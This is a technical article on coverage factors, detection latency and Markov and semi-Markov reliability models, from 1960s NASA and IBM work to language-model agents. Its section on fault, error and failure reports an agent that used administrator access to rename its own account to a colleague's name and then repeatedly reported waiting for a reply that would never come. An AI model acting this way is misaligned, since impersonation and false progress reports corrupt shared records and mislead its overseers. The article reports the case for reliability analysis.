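# Imperfect fault coverage and detection latency in Markov reliability models

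## Faults, detection and Markov chains

A fault-tolerant system keeps working after some of its parts fail. It needs redundancy, meaning spare parts or duplicate computations, and a mechanism that detects faults and puts the redundancy to use. Flight controls, nuclear plants and data storage all rely on such mechanisms, which are imperfect. For example, a standby server doesn't help if the primary server's wrong answers go undetected. *Imperfect Fault Coverage*, a chapter of the textbook *Dynamic System Reliability*, describes how an unhandled fault can spread and bring down a system that still has enough spares, and dates wide recognition of the problem to 1969. Bobbio (1990), in the survey *Dependability analysis of fault-tolerant systems*, credits a group at IBM with condensing the mechanism into a single number, the coverage factor.

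Engineers calculate the reliability of these systems because they cannot test it directly. Designers of flight-critical electronics often aim for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, according to Butler and Johnson's NASA tutorial *Techniques for Modeling the Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (1995). White, of NASA's Langley Research Center, calculates in *Designing Fault-Injection Experiments for the Reliability of Embedded Systems* that 1,000 aircraft would have to stay in the air for 21,000 years to demonstrate this. Engineers therefore build a mathematical model, usually a Markov chain, measure its parameters, and compute the reliability from it. Researchers now apply the same mathematics to language-model agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to work through a task step by step.

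### Fault, error and failure

Reliability engineering distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, though everyday speech uses the words interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard definitions. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error.

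Suppose radiation strikes a memory chip and flips one bit in a bank's stored exchange rate. The strike is the fault, and the wrong rate in memory is the error. The failure occurs when the bank converts a payment at that rate. The error is latent until it is detected, and if the nightly update overwrites the rate before anyone uses it, no failure follows. A fault can also be dormant, such as a bug in a branch of code that no input has yet reached. The labels depend on where one draws the boundary of the system, since the failure of a component is a fault in the larger system that contains it.

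*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three terms for agents. An agent there is a model plus a harness, the software that assembles the model's input, calls the tools, tracks state and schedules checks. One attempt at a task is an agent run, and its record of actions and observations is a trajectory. In one example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which was using the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, and the run ended after 22 minutes without the repository being copied.

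The fault here is the decision to rename an account instead of searching the directory, which would have found the colleague. The errors are a false user record in the chat system and, in the agent's working state, the false premise that Alex has received the question. The failure is the unfinished task. Two observations in the trajectory showed evidence of the mistake, but nothing in the run flagged it, so the errors stayed latent to the end. A checksum will expose a flipped bit, but it would not have exposed these errors, because every stored item was intact and the problem was in what the items meant.

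### Coverage and its stages

Coverage, written c, is "the probability that a system recovers when a fault occurs" (Dugan and Trivedi, 1989, *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*). It is conditional on a fault having occurred, so it does not measure how often faults occur. A machine with 1,000 faults a year and a coverage of 0.999 has an average of one uncovered fault a year, as does a machine with ten faults a year and a coverage of 0.9.

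Recovery takes several stages. The system must detect that something is wrong, locate the faulty part, isolate it so that the damage does not spread, and restore correct operation. Each stage can fail, so coverage is a product:

c = P(detect) × P(locate, given detection) × P(isolate, given location) × P(recover, given isolation)

With invented values of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97 for its factors, c is about 0.93. The mechanism as a whole therefore loses about seven faults in a hundred, although the detector misses only one. Detection coverage, the share of faults or errors detected, is only the first factor in the product. In a system that repairs on demand, c cannot exceed detection coverage. This limit does not apply to systems that mask errors without detecting them, for instance by taking a majority vote among three computers. White observes that authors use "coverage" for anything from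 simple detection to complete recovery and reconfiguration, so a published coverage figure means little unless one knows which stages it includes.

Avižienis and colleagues identify two broad sources of low coverage. The recovery mechanism may itself contain faults, or its designers may have prepared for the wrong faults, for example by assuming that components fail independently when a common cause can make several fail at once.

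A single coverage value also leaves out timing. Arlat and Crouzet (1996), in *Estimation of time-dependent coverage*, point out that dependability is sensitive both to the final value of coverage and to how coverage is distributed over time. The delay between the occurrence of an error and its detection is the detection latency, D. One detector might catch every error after an hour, while another might catch 95% of them within a millisecond. The better choice depends on how soon a second fault or an irreversible action is likely to occur.

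### Two states and one rate

A Markov chain describes a system as a set of states and the chances of moving between them. Those chances depend only on the present state, not on how or when the system reached it.

The smallest useful example is a single computer with two states, working and failed, and one arrow from working to failed. The arrow is labelled with a transition rate, λ (lambda), which means that a working computer fails with probability λ·dt during a very short interval dt. No arrow leads out of the failed state, so a system that enters it stays there. This is called an absorbing state, and Butler and Johnson also call it a "death state".

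The probability that the computer has failed by time t is F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt). The hazard is the rate of failure among computers that have not failed yet, h(t) = F′(t) / (1 − F(t)). F′(t) is λe^(−λt) and the share still working, 1 − F(t), is e^(−λt), so the hazard equals λ at every moment. The mean time to failure is 1/λ.

Butler and Johnson use a failure rate λ of 10⁻⁴ per hour for a processor. That gives a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours, a little over a year, and a chance of about one in a thousand that the processor fails during a ten-hour flight. The target of one in a billion is a million times stricter, which is why redundancy is needed. The median life is only about 0.693/λ, or 6,900 hours, and just 37% of such processors reach the mean. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards institute's engineering handbook, recommends the exponential model for the long period between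 early defects and wear-out, when a component's failure rate is roughly constant. It adds that the exponential distribution is the only one with a constant failure rate.

### The age of an error

A constant hazard means that a processor with five years of service is as likely to fail tomorrow as a new one. This is a fair approximation for electronics in mid-life, but it can be a poor one for error detection.

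Suppose a self-test runs once a minute and finds every error. If errors occur at random moments, they remain undetected for 30 seconds on average and never for more than 60. A Markov chain with the same average detection time has a detection rate of two per minute, which leaves e^(−2), or about 14%, of errors undetected after a full minute. If an error becomes harmful only after a minute, the chain predicts damage that the real system would never suffer.

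In a Markov chain, the state "error present" does not record how long the error has been there. A semi-Markov model keeps the states but allows any distribution of waiting times. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Semi-Markov process* defines such a model by the probability p_ij that state j comes next after state i, and the distribution F_ij(x) of the time that move takes, for each pair of states. The ordinary continuous-time Markov chain is the special case in which the waits in each state are exponential with the same rate whichever state comes next. If every wait lasts exactly one step, the result is a discrete-time chain. *Semi-Markov and Markov Regenerative Models*, a set of textbook slides by Trivedi and Bobbio (2017), states that a semi-Markov process has the Markov property only at the moment it enters a state. After that, its future also depends on how long it has been in the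 state.

In one of Butler and Johnson's examples, three computers vote on every result, and when one fails, the system has to identify and remove it before another fails. Experiments had shown that the time this takes is not exponentially distributed, so they use a semi-Markov model, which gives the recovery transition a general distribution instead of a constant rate. Semi-Markov models are far harder to solve than Markov models. An alternative is to split the state by the error's age, into "error one step old", "error two steps old" and so on. The future then depends only on the present state again, so whether a process counts as Markov depends partly on what the modeller chooses to record.

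### The simplest model of an agent run

For agents, the natural unit of time is usually the step. Suppose a task needs N steps, each step is correct with probability p independently of the others, and one wrong step makes the run fail. The probability of success is then p^N. At p = 0.99, it falls below one half at 69 steps, to 37% at 100 and to 5% at 300. At p = 0.999, it doesn't fall below one half until 693 steps. This model is the two-state chain in discrete time, with a hazard of 1 − p at every step.

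Wang and colleagues present the formula only as a baseline, partly because errors at different steps may depend on one another. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that agents' reliability falls more than proportionally as tasks get longer, and infers that step errors are not independent. But dependence does not always reduce reliability. If 1% of steps were wrong on average but all the wrong steps fell in 1% of runs, 99% of runs would be flawless at any length.

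The baseline makes two further assumptions that more realistic models drop. One is that every error is fatal. Wang and colleagues instead add a contaminated state between clean and failed. At each step, a clean run acquires an error with probability q, and a contaminated run returns to clean with probability r or fails for good with probability b. In their illustrative example, with q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, raising r from 0 to 0.25 increases the chance of surviving 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. Real agents may be nearer the low end of this range for r. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that agents seldom recover from their first mistake and rarely even detect it, though they call this result directional because their samples were small.

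The other assumption is that an error's age does not matter. The three-state chain still makes it, since r and b are the same for an error one step old as for one fifty steps old. Age could matter because damage accumulates until repair is impossible, a point known as lock-in, or because errors differ in kind. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) separates syntax errors, which the software executing a tool call catches, from errors of meaning, which run silently, and gives each kind its own recovery rate.

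In a mixture like that, the pooled chance of detection falls with age even if each kind of error is memoryless, so that no individual error becomes harder to find. Say that half of all errors have a 50% chance of detection at each step and the other half a 2% chance. A fresh error then has a 26% chance of detection at its first step. Among errors that have survived five steps, nearly all are of the 2% kind, so the chance of detection at the next step is under 4%.

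A more basic doubt is whether Markov chains are suitable here at all. A language model conditions on everything in its context, so its next action can depend on any earlier step. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models chains of reasoning as Markov chains but presents this as an assumption, not an exact description. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits an absorbing chain to recorded agent traces and treats the output as meaningful only when goodness-of-fit checks support it. That seems the right approach, because a three-state chain can still give useful predictions about averages over many runs if someone checks them against data.

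### Where the numbers come from

Butler and Johnson warn that a model is useless if it depends on parameters nobody can measure. For computers, the slow rates, at which components fail, can be estimated from field records. The fast rates, at which the system recovers, are measured by fault injection, in which an experimenter deliberately causes a fault and times the response. Researchers who study agents use their own versions of both methods, along with others that rely on reading trajectories.

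| Evidence | What it can measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection into computers | Coverage and detection latency, because the experimenter knows when each fault began | How often faults arise in ordinary use |
| Error injection into agent runs | Recovery and delay, counted in steps, and the loss of success that an error causes | Whether agents' own errors behave like the injected ones |
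| Field records of hardware | How often real components show errors | When a latent error began, and how many errors nobody found |
| Failed agent runs traced backwards | Where the decisive error entered and how long before the end | Coverage, because runs that recovered and succeeded are missing from the sample |
| Agent errors followed forwards | The chance of repair at each age of the error | Errors that the annotators overlooked |
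| Tests of detectors on known errors | Detection coverage and false alarms | Whether a repair follows the alarm |

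## Reliability formulas: how missed faults limit redundancy

Coverage entered reliability engineering through research on self-repairing computers. Dorrough (1969), in *A Methodical Approach to Analyzing and Synthesizing a Self-Repairing Computer*, divided self-repair into detecting a failure and correcting it, and modelled a computer's decline as transitions between Markov states. Bouricius, Carter and Schneider of IBM introduced the coverage factor in a 1969 conference paper.

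The idea seems to be about two years older than that paper. In the NASA memorandum *Trends in Reliability Modeling Technology for Fault Tolerant Systems*, Bavuso (1979) traces the probabilistic concept of coverage to a 1967 report by Roth and colleagues. Carter's memoir *Experiences in Fault Tolerant Computing, 1947–1971* cites the report as a study by Roth, Bouricius, Carter and Schneider of a self-repairing computer. Bouricius, Carter and colleagues (1971) summarised four years of their modelling work in *Reliability Modeling for Fault-Tolerant Computers*, so that work also began in about 1967.

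Arnold (1973), in *The Concept of Coverage and Its Effect on the Reliability Model*, applied coverage to systems that are repaired while running. Arnold studied duplication, in which a second unit stands ready to take over from the first. In principle, only two faults together can stop a duplicated system, but Arnold pointed out that some critical single faults can generally stop it too, and that even a few of them can severely reduce the mean time to failure and increase the expected downtime. A three-state Markov chain is enough to show the size of the effect.

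### Two units with repair

*Reliability calculation of a parallel redundant system* uses two cooling fans as its example. A covered fault in one fan leaves the other to do all the cooling, while an uncovered fault in either fan stops the system at once. When only one fan is left, any fault stops the system, so coverage no longer matters.

In this model, each unit fails at rate λ and repairs finish at rate μ, so a repair takes 1/μ hours on average. The states are "both units working", "one unit working" and "system failed". Either unit can fail, so the first fault arrives at rate 2λ. A covered fault leaves one unit working, at rate 2λc, while an uncovered fault causes system failure immediately, at rate 2λ(1 − c). When one unit is working, a repair restores the other at rate μ, and a second fault causes system failure at rate λ.

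Let T₂ be the mean time to system failure starting with two working units, and T₁ the same starting with one. A pair runs for 1/(2λ) hours on average before its first fault, and with probability c it then has a further T₁ to come. A lone unit waits 1/(λ + μ) hours on average for either a repair or a second fault, and the repair comes first with probability μ/(λ + μ). This gives two equations:

T₂ = 1/(2λ) + c·T₁

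T₁ = 1/(λ + μ) + [μ/(λ + μ)]·T₂

Substituting the second into the first gives the mean time to failure of the pair:

T₂ = (λ + μ + 2cλ) / (2λ(λ + (1 − c)μ))

With a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, as for the processor in the previous section, and a mean repair time of one hour, T₂ is about 50 million hours if coverage is perfect and about 495,000 hours if it is 0.99. Missing one fault in a hundred therefore reduces the mean life by 99%. A company with 1,000 such pairs would see about one system failure every six years with perfect coverage, and about 18 a year with a coverage of 0.99.

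The loss is so large because double faults are rare. An uncovered fault always causes a system failure, but a covered fault causes one only if the remaining unit fails during the one-hour repair, which has a chance of about 1 in 10,000. At a coverage of 0.99, uncovered faults therefore cause about 99% of all system failures.

| Coverage c | Mean life, one-hour repair (hours) | Mean life, 100-hour repair (hours) | Limit as repair time approaches zero (hours) |
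|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 million | 515,000 | none |
| 0.9999 | 25 million | 510,000 | 50 million |
| 0.999 | 4.5 million | 468,000 | 5 million |
| 0.99 | 495,000 | 257,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.95 | 99,800 | 85,800 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The last column is 1/(2λ(1 − c)), the value that T₂ approaches as μ grows. It is the mean time to the first uncovered fault in a pair that always has both units working. Faster repair cannot raise the mean life above this limit. At a coverage of 0.99 with one-hour repair, the mean life is 99% of the limit, and repairing ten times as fast would add less than 1%. Raising coverage to 0.999 would multiply the mean life by nine.

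Sanders (2006), in slides for a course on computer system analysis, plots the ratio of a pair's mean life to that of a single unit and notes that a change in coverage of only 10⁻³ reduces this gain by an order of magnitude. This holds when repair is very fast compared with failure. In the table, lowering coverage from 1 to 0.999 divides the mean life by eleven if repair takes an hour, but reduces it by only 9% if repair takes 100 hours. As a rule of thumb, missed faults become the main cause of system failure once 1 − c exceeds λ/μ.

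At a coverage of one half, the formula reduces to 1/λ, the mean life of a single unit, whatever the repair rate. Below one half, a duplicated system has a shorter mean life than a single unit. Faster repair shortens it further by restoring the full pair sooner, because a full pair has fatal faults at the rate 2λ(1 − c), which is higher than the rate λ for a lone unit.

The mean life can also hide the effect of coverage. Without repair, μ is zero and the mean life is (1 + 2c)/(2λ), which is 15,000 hours at perfect coverage and only slightly less, 14,900, at 0.99. But over a ten-hour mission, the chance of system failure rises from about 1 in a million to 21 in a million. The two units seldom both fail within ten hours, so even a few missed faults account for most of the risk, whereas over several years both units will probably fail anyway.

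Butler and Johnson find the same sensitivity in three computers that vote on every result. C is the share of faults that do not bring down the system on their own. With λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour and a ten-hour flight, the probability of system failure is 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ at C = 1, 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ at 0.99 and 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ at 0.9. A single computer would fail with probability 10⁻³, so at C = 0.9 the two extra computers reduce the risk by a factor of only about three.

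A cheaper design relies on processors that halt when they fail. A switch passes on the output of one processor and changes to the other when no data arrives. A fault in the unselected processor does no immediate harm, so a missed fault is fatal only when the selected processor keeps producing wrong but plausible answers. Butler and Johnson cite studies in which about 90% of processor faults caused a halt. Even with a perfect switch, that would lower the failure probability for a ten-hour flight only from 10⁻³ to about 10⁻⁴, far above the target of 10⁻⁹.

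### The best number of units

With imperfect coverage, adding a third or fourth unit to a two-unit system improves reliability only up to a point, because each extra unit is another place where an uncovered fault can occur.

A system of n parallel units runs a mission without repairs and needs only one working unit. Each unit fails during the mission with probability p, independently of the others, and each failure is covered with probability c. A unit therefore has an uncovered failure with probability p(1 − c) and a covered one with probability pc. The system survives if no unit has an uncovered failure and at least one unit is still working.

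The probability that no unit has an uncovered failure is (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ. This includes the case in which every unit has failed in a covered way, which has probability (pc)ⁿ and still leaves no working unit. Subtracting that case gives the reliability, and subtracting the reliability from 1 gives the probability of system failure:

U(n) = 1 − (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ + (pc)ⁿ

The table gives the result for p = 0.01, roughly the chance that the processor above fails in 100 hours.

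| Number of units | Failures per million missions, c = 0.99 | Failures per million missions, c = 0.999 | Failures per million missions, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 298 | 120 | 100 |
| 3 | 301 | 31 | 1 |
| 4 | 400 | 40 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 500 | 50 | 0.0001 |

The system is most reliable with two units when coverage is 0.99, and with three when coverage is 0.999. At 0.99, a system with five units fails more often than one with two. If coverage were perfect, each added unit would divide the probability of system failure by 100.

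An extra unit saves the mission if all n existing units have covered failures and the new one survives, which has probability (pc)ⁿ(1 − p). It causes the mission to fail if the system would have survived without it and the new unit has an uncovered failure, which has probability of about p(1 − c). At a coverage of 0.99, the third unit saves 97 missions in a million and loses 100. The fourth loses about as many as the third but saves only about one.

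The optimal number of units also falls as the units become more reliable. With p = 0.1 and a coverage of 0.99, three units are best. With p = 0.001, two are best even at a coverage of 0.999, though the difference between two and three is tiny.

Amari, Dugan and Misra (1999), in *Optimal reliability of systems subject to imperfect fault-coverage*, derive policies for a much wider range of systems, including majority-vote systems and k-out-of-n systems, which need k of their n units to work. The units need not be identical, and the results allow for common-cause failures. Amari, Pham and Dill (2004), in *Optimal design of k-out-of-n:G subsystems subjected to imperfect fault-coverage*, add cost to the problem. Cost can lower the best number of units but never raise it, since a unit beyond the most reliable number costs money and makes failure more likely.

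Majority voting does not remove the problem if some single faults can still stop the whole system. In Butler and Johnson's example, with C = 0.99, replacing the three computers with five would raise the failure probability from 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ to about 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. They calculate that five much more reliable computers, each with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, would need C above 0.999998 to bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹. If no single fault could stop the system, the same five computers would have a failure probability of 10⁻¹¹.

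The formula for U(n) assumes that each new unit adds its own uncovered faults. If the uncovered faults all occur in a shared part, such as the switch between two processors, their number does not grow with n. Extra units then stop improving reliability but do not reduce it. A designer therefore needs to know where uncovered faults occur as well as how many there are.

Redundancy can also do harm when the system detects every fault immediately, if a second fault arrives during recovery from the first. Bavuso reports a NASA model of the Fault Tolerant Multiprocessor, an aircraft computer design with ten processors, five data buses and either eight or ten memory modules. In this model, any such near-coincident fault brings down the system, and the version with ten memory modules was more likely to fail over ten hours. If all processors, buses and memory modules failed and recovered at the same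 rates, going from 23 components to 25 would increase the number of ways to pick a first and a second faulty component from 506 to 600, or by 19%.

This result is partly due to a simplification in the model. To reduce about ten million states to 865, the analysts treated every near-coincident fault as fatal, although the real machine could recover from many double faults. Bavuso expected that relaxing this assumption would favour more redundancy. The case for a low optimal level of redundancy is therefore stronger when a single missed fault really can stop the whole system than when the modeller has assumed so for convenience.

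### Three kinds of coverage model

The formula for U(n) gives each component a fixed coverage, regardless of what has happened to the others. Engineers call this element-level coverage. It suits units that check themselves, since the number of other processors doesn't affect how well a processor's self-test works.

While a voting system has three or more computers running, the majority can outvote a faulty one and identify it. When only two remain and they disagree, the system cannot tell from the vote which is wrong. Butler and Johnson note that if the system can then only guess, with an even chance of being right, keeping both is no better than dropping to a single computer after the previous fault. This matches the result for two units at c = 0.5.

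Fault-level coverage allows for this by making c depend on how many units have already failed. Myers (2008), in *Achievable Limits on the Reliability of k-out-of-n:G Systems*, recommends it for systems that choose among their units mainly by voting. Myers finds that the best number of units is two under element-level coverage and four under fault-level coverage, for fairly reliable components and a wide range of realistic coverage values. The lowest achievable failure probabilities under the two models differ by several orders of magnitude.

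An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Let p be 0.01 again, and suppose that a voting system misses one fault in 100,000 while at least three units are running, but one in 100 when two are left. The expected number of failures per million missions is then 4.3 with three units, 0.45 with four and 0.50 with five, so four units are best. The best result with a fixed coverage of 0.99 was 298, so a designer who used the wrong coverage model could overestimate the number of failures by a factor of over 600 and reject the system as a result. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a model with near-perfect coverage of early faults would greatly overstate the reliability of a system that relies on self-tests.

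A third kind of model, performance-dependent coverage, lets c vary with the performance of the units still working. It is relevant when the same units do both the work and the checking. For instance, servers under heavy load might have little time to test one another. Suppose that adding a third server to a pair frees enough capacity to raise coverage from 0.99 to 0.995 for all three. With p = 0.01, the expected number of failures per million missions falls from 298 to 151. If coverage had stayed at 0.99, the third server would have slightly increased the expected number of failures.

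All these calculations treat an uncovered fault as immediately fatal, but sometimes a missed fault only uses up redundancy. Butler and Johnson model a system of four voting computers that cannot detect some faults and so cannot remove the faulty computer. The other three continue to outvote it, and the system fails only when another fault breaks the majority. With a detection coverage of 0.9 and a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, their model gives a failure probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁷ over ten hours. If every missed fault were fatal, the probability would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴, several hundred times higher.

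### What the formulas take as given

All of these formulas take c as an input, and their results are most sensitive to it in the systems that need to be most reliable. Butler and Johnson regard a requirement such as C > 0.999998 as impractical to verify by experiment. Showing it with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million injected faults without a miss. They suggest designing the system so that no single fault can stop it, which removes the parameter from the model. In the multiprocessor analysis that Bavuso describes, the analysts used educated guesses for the fault-recovery rates.

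The value of c also depends on the mix of faults. Bavuso describes a NASA program, CARE II, that calculates coverage separately for different classes of fault and for the detectors that might find them. Suppose that a system covers 99.9% of permanent faults and 90% of transient ones, which disappear after a short time. If one fault in ten is transient, overall coverage is about 0.989. If half are transient, it is about 0.95. For the pair with one-hour repair, this change would reduce the mean life from about 455,000 hours to 99,000, even with the same total fault rate and the same detectors. A coverage figure measured in a laboratory can therefore mislead if the mix of faults in service is different.

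Finally, the formulas omit detection latency. They assume that the system handles a covered fault immediately, and the multiprocessor analysis likewise assumed zero latency. Dugan and Trivedi instead calculate c from a separate model of the recovery process, which includes events that can interfere with recovery.

In a machine with 25 modules that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, if recovery from a fault takes 36 seconds, or 0.01 hours, the chance that one of the other 24 modules fails during recovery is 24 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.01, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. If such a second fault is fatal, coverage cannot exceed 0.999976, even if the detector catches every fault. The machine has an average of 0.025 faults in ten hours, so near-coincident faults alone give it a failure probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is 600 times the target for flight-critical electronics. Halving the recovery time would halve this risk,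 but a model with a constant c has no parameter for recovery time.

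## Models that separate rare faults from fast recovery

A model can account for recovery time by giving recovery its own states, such as "fault present", "error detected" and "switching to a spare". In the 1970s, engineers tried this on the Fault Tolerant Multiprocessor (FTMP), the aircraft computer from the previous section. NASA also sponsored SIFT, a second experimental flight-control computer. *Computer Aided Reliability, Availability, and Safety Modeling for Fault-Tolerant Computer Systems* (Shooman, 1991) gives the goal for both machines as a mean time to failure of one billion hours.

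*CARE III Final Report, Phase I, Volume I* (Stiffler, Bryant and Guccione, 1979) describes an attempt to calculate reliability from a chain with 146 states. The chain was this large even though the engineers had simplified it by treating any system with more than two undetected faults, or more than three faults in total, as failed. Solving it took so much computer time that they calculated the reliability for only the first second of operation. With a chain of 11 states, they calculated it for the first 40 seconds and extrapolated to longer flights.

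Part of the difficulty is the number of states. Dugan, Bavuso and Boyd (1993), in *Tutorial*, count over 134 million combinations of working and failed parts in a machine with 27 components, before adding any states for recovery. The other part is the range of speeds, since faults arrive weeks or months apart while recovery takes milliseconds or seconds. Mathematicians call such equations "stiff". A simple solver advances in time steps that cannot be much longer than the fastest process in the model. If recovery takes a tenth of a second, a ten-hour flight needs about 360,000 steps, and almost nothing happens in most of them. Special solvers for stiff equations can take longer steps, but they still have to track all the states.

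### Two models instead of one

Trivedi and Geist (1981), in *A Tutorial on the CARE III Approach to Reliability Modeling*, explain a way around both problems called behavioral decomposition. The analyst solves one model for the arrival of faults and another for how the system responds to a fault, then combines the results. This differs from the older practice of dividing a machine into processors, memories and buses and analysing each separately, which works only if the parts fail and recover independently.

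Dugan and colleagues demonstrate the method with HARP, a program from Duke University and NASA. Their example is a computer with three processors, two memories and a bus that connects them. The computer works as long as one processor can reach one memory.

The first model is the fault-occurrence and repair model. Its states record how many processors and memories still work, and its arrows represent faults. The system works in six states and fails when it runs out of processors or memories or loses the bus. The analyst can draw this model as a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that cause system failure, and HARP converts the tree into a Markov chain.

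The second model is the fault- and error-handling model. It begins when a fault occurs and ends at one of four exits:

| Exit | What happens | Effect on the first model |
|---|---|---|
| Transient restoration (R) | The fault disappears and the system restores correct operation | None |
| Permanent coverage (C) | The system isolates the faulty component and removes it | One working component fewer |
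| Single-point failure (S) | The error spreads undetected, or the system cannot isolate the component | System failure |
| Near-coincident fault | A second fault interferes before recovery is complete | System failure |

The coverage factor from the previous section is the combined probability of exits R and C, because the system survives the fault in both cases.

This second model can include several recovery stages, each with its own timing. In one hypothetical example, a processor with an error waits a tenth of a second in case the fault is transient, then retries the instruction for up to half a second. If the error persists, it returns to a checkpoint and repeats the work. If that fails, the system removes the processor. Dugan and colleagues assume that 90% of faults are transient and last a quarter of a second on average. The exit probabilities are then about 0.70 for R, 0.27 for C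 and 0.04 for S. The retries fail to clear about 23% of transient faults, and in most of those cases the system discards a healthy processor.

The analyst combines the models by replacing each recovery process with a branch point, which gives the instantaneous-jump model. A fault now leads immediately to one of the exits, with the probabilities from the second model. This removes the fast states from the chain, so the remaining equations are no longer stiff.

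### An example with two memories

The same tutorial has a recovery model for memory faults that is simple enough to work through by hand. An error-correcting code repairs any fault that affects a single bit, as 98% of faults do. The system detects 95% of the others, and recovers from 85% of those it detects. The exit probabilities are:

P(R) = 0.98

P(C) = 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.01615

P(S) = 0.02 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 0.00385

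Each memory has a fault rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, so with two memories the first fault arrives at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying this by the exit probabilities gives the rates out of the state "both memories working":

| From | To | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Both memories working | One memory working | 3.23 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Both memories working | System failed | 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| One memory working | System failed | 10⁻⁵ |

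Faults that leave by exit R don't appear in the table because they return the system to its previous state. Over ten hours, the probability of a single-point failure is about 7.7 × 10⁻⁷. The probability of losing both memories one after the other is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the same figure Dugan and colleagues report. Uncovered faults therefore account for nearly all the risk.

The last row of the table is simplified. HARP puts a recovery model only between two working states, so it counts every fault in the last memory as fatal, although the error-correcting code would repair 98% of these faults. The simplification makes almost no difference in this example because losing both memories is so unlikely.

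Calculating the probability of the fourth exit requires the recovery time. Recovery from a detected multiple-bit error takes 0.45 seconds on average. Faults in the three processors, the bus or the other memory arrive at a combined rate of about 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, so the chance that one of them interrupts the recovery is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. This is negligible compared with the other ways recovery can fail. However, in comments that Shooman prints, White says that overlapping faults can range from an insignificant cause of system failure to the dominant one.

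If interfering faults arrive at rate γ and recovery takes a random time T, the probability of interference is 1 − E[e^(−γT)], where E stands for the average. When γT is small, this is very close to γE[T] − γ²E[T²]/2, so an experimenter needs to measure only the mean of T and the mean of its square, not the whole distribution of recovery times. Dugan and colleagues give these means as 0.45 and 0.25 for the memory.

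### CARE III, HARP, SHARPE and SURE

CARE III, which Raytheon developed for NASA, came before HARP and handles recovery differently. It groups all surviving states with the same number of faults into one and calculates the rate at which systems in that group fail, rather than giving each fault a fixed probability of being covered. The rate changes over time because it depends on how many of the faults the system is still handling. Trivedi and Geist show how to calculate it from the small recovery model without first solving the full model.

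The program allows failure rates to change with a component's age, for example according to a Weibull distribution, in which the hazard rises or falls as a power of time. It measures age from the start of the mission, so it cannot model repairs, which would reset a component's age to zero. Recovery times can have any distribution.

CARE III also simplifies the calculation by initially assuming perfect coverage. It calculates the probability of each possible number of faults by a given time, then uses those probabilities to estimate the number of uncovered faults. In an example with two units, Trivedi and Geist find that this overstates the probability of system failure from an uncovered fault. If recovery is very fast, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1/c, where c is the coverage. The error is about 1% at a coverage of 0.99, but at 0.5 the estimate is twice the correct value.

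HARP's branch points are easier to follow, and its recovery models can use fixed, uniform or exponential times. In SHARPE, another program from Duke University, the analyst decides how to divide the model. SHARPE can solve a recovery process as a semi-Markov model and pass the result to a Markov chain or fault tree. Its distributions are sums of terms of the form a·tᵏ·e^(bt), which can approximate many other distributions. It can also give its answer as a formula in t.

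SURE keeps recovery in the model and computes upper and lower bounds on the probability of system failure rather than an exact solution. Butler (1986), in *The SURE Reliability Analysis Program*, bases these bounds on a theorem by White. The algebraic formulas for the bounds use the means and variances of the recovery times.

Three voting computers show how such bounds are possible. Suppose that each fails at rate λ, a flight lasts T hours, and recovery takes a random time R. The system fails if a second fault arrives during recovery from the first. The probability of a first fault is at most 3λT, and the probability that one of the other two computers then fails during recovery is at most 2λE[R]. This gives an upper bound:

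P(failure) ≤ 3λT × 2λE[R]

One can get a lower bound by counting only the failures in which the first fault arrives at least 100 seconds before the end of the flight and the second follows within 100 seconds. This omits very few failures if long recoveries are rare, and the mean and variance of R limit how common they can be. With λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour, a ten-hour flight, and a recovery time whose mean and standard deviation are both one second, the lower and upper bounds are 1.65 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.67 × 10⁻¹⁰. They hold for any recovery-time distribution with that mean and standard deviation. An exact solution would improve precision by less than 1%, far less than the uncertainty in λ.

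White lists the conditions for such bounds in *Upper and lower bounds for semi-Markov reliability models of reconfigurable systems*. Components must fail independently at a low constant rate, and recovery must be independent of fault arrivals. The means and variances of recovery times must be small. The model must be semi-Markov, and the system must be "well designed".

| Program | Treatment of recovery | Times to failure | Recovery times | Result |
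|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE III | Separate model, converted into failure rates that change over time | Constant or age-dependent rates, no repair | Any distribution | Approximation |
| HARP | Separate model, replaced by branch points | Constant rates in the tutorial | Fixed, uniform, exponential and others | Approximation |
| SHARPE | Separate model if the analyst chooses | Sums of terms a·tᵏ·e^(bt) | Sums of terms a·tᵏ·e^(bt) | Exact solution of each model |
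| SURE | Remains part of one semi-Markov model | Constant rates | Any distribution with a small mean and variance | Upper and lower bounds |

### The dispute over accuracy

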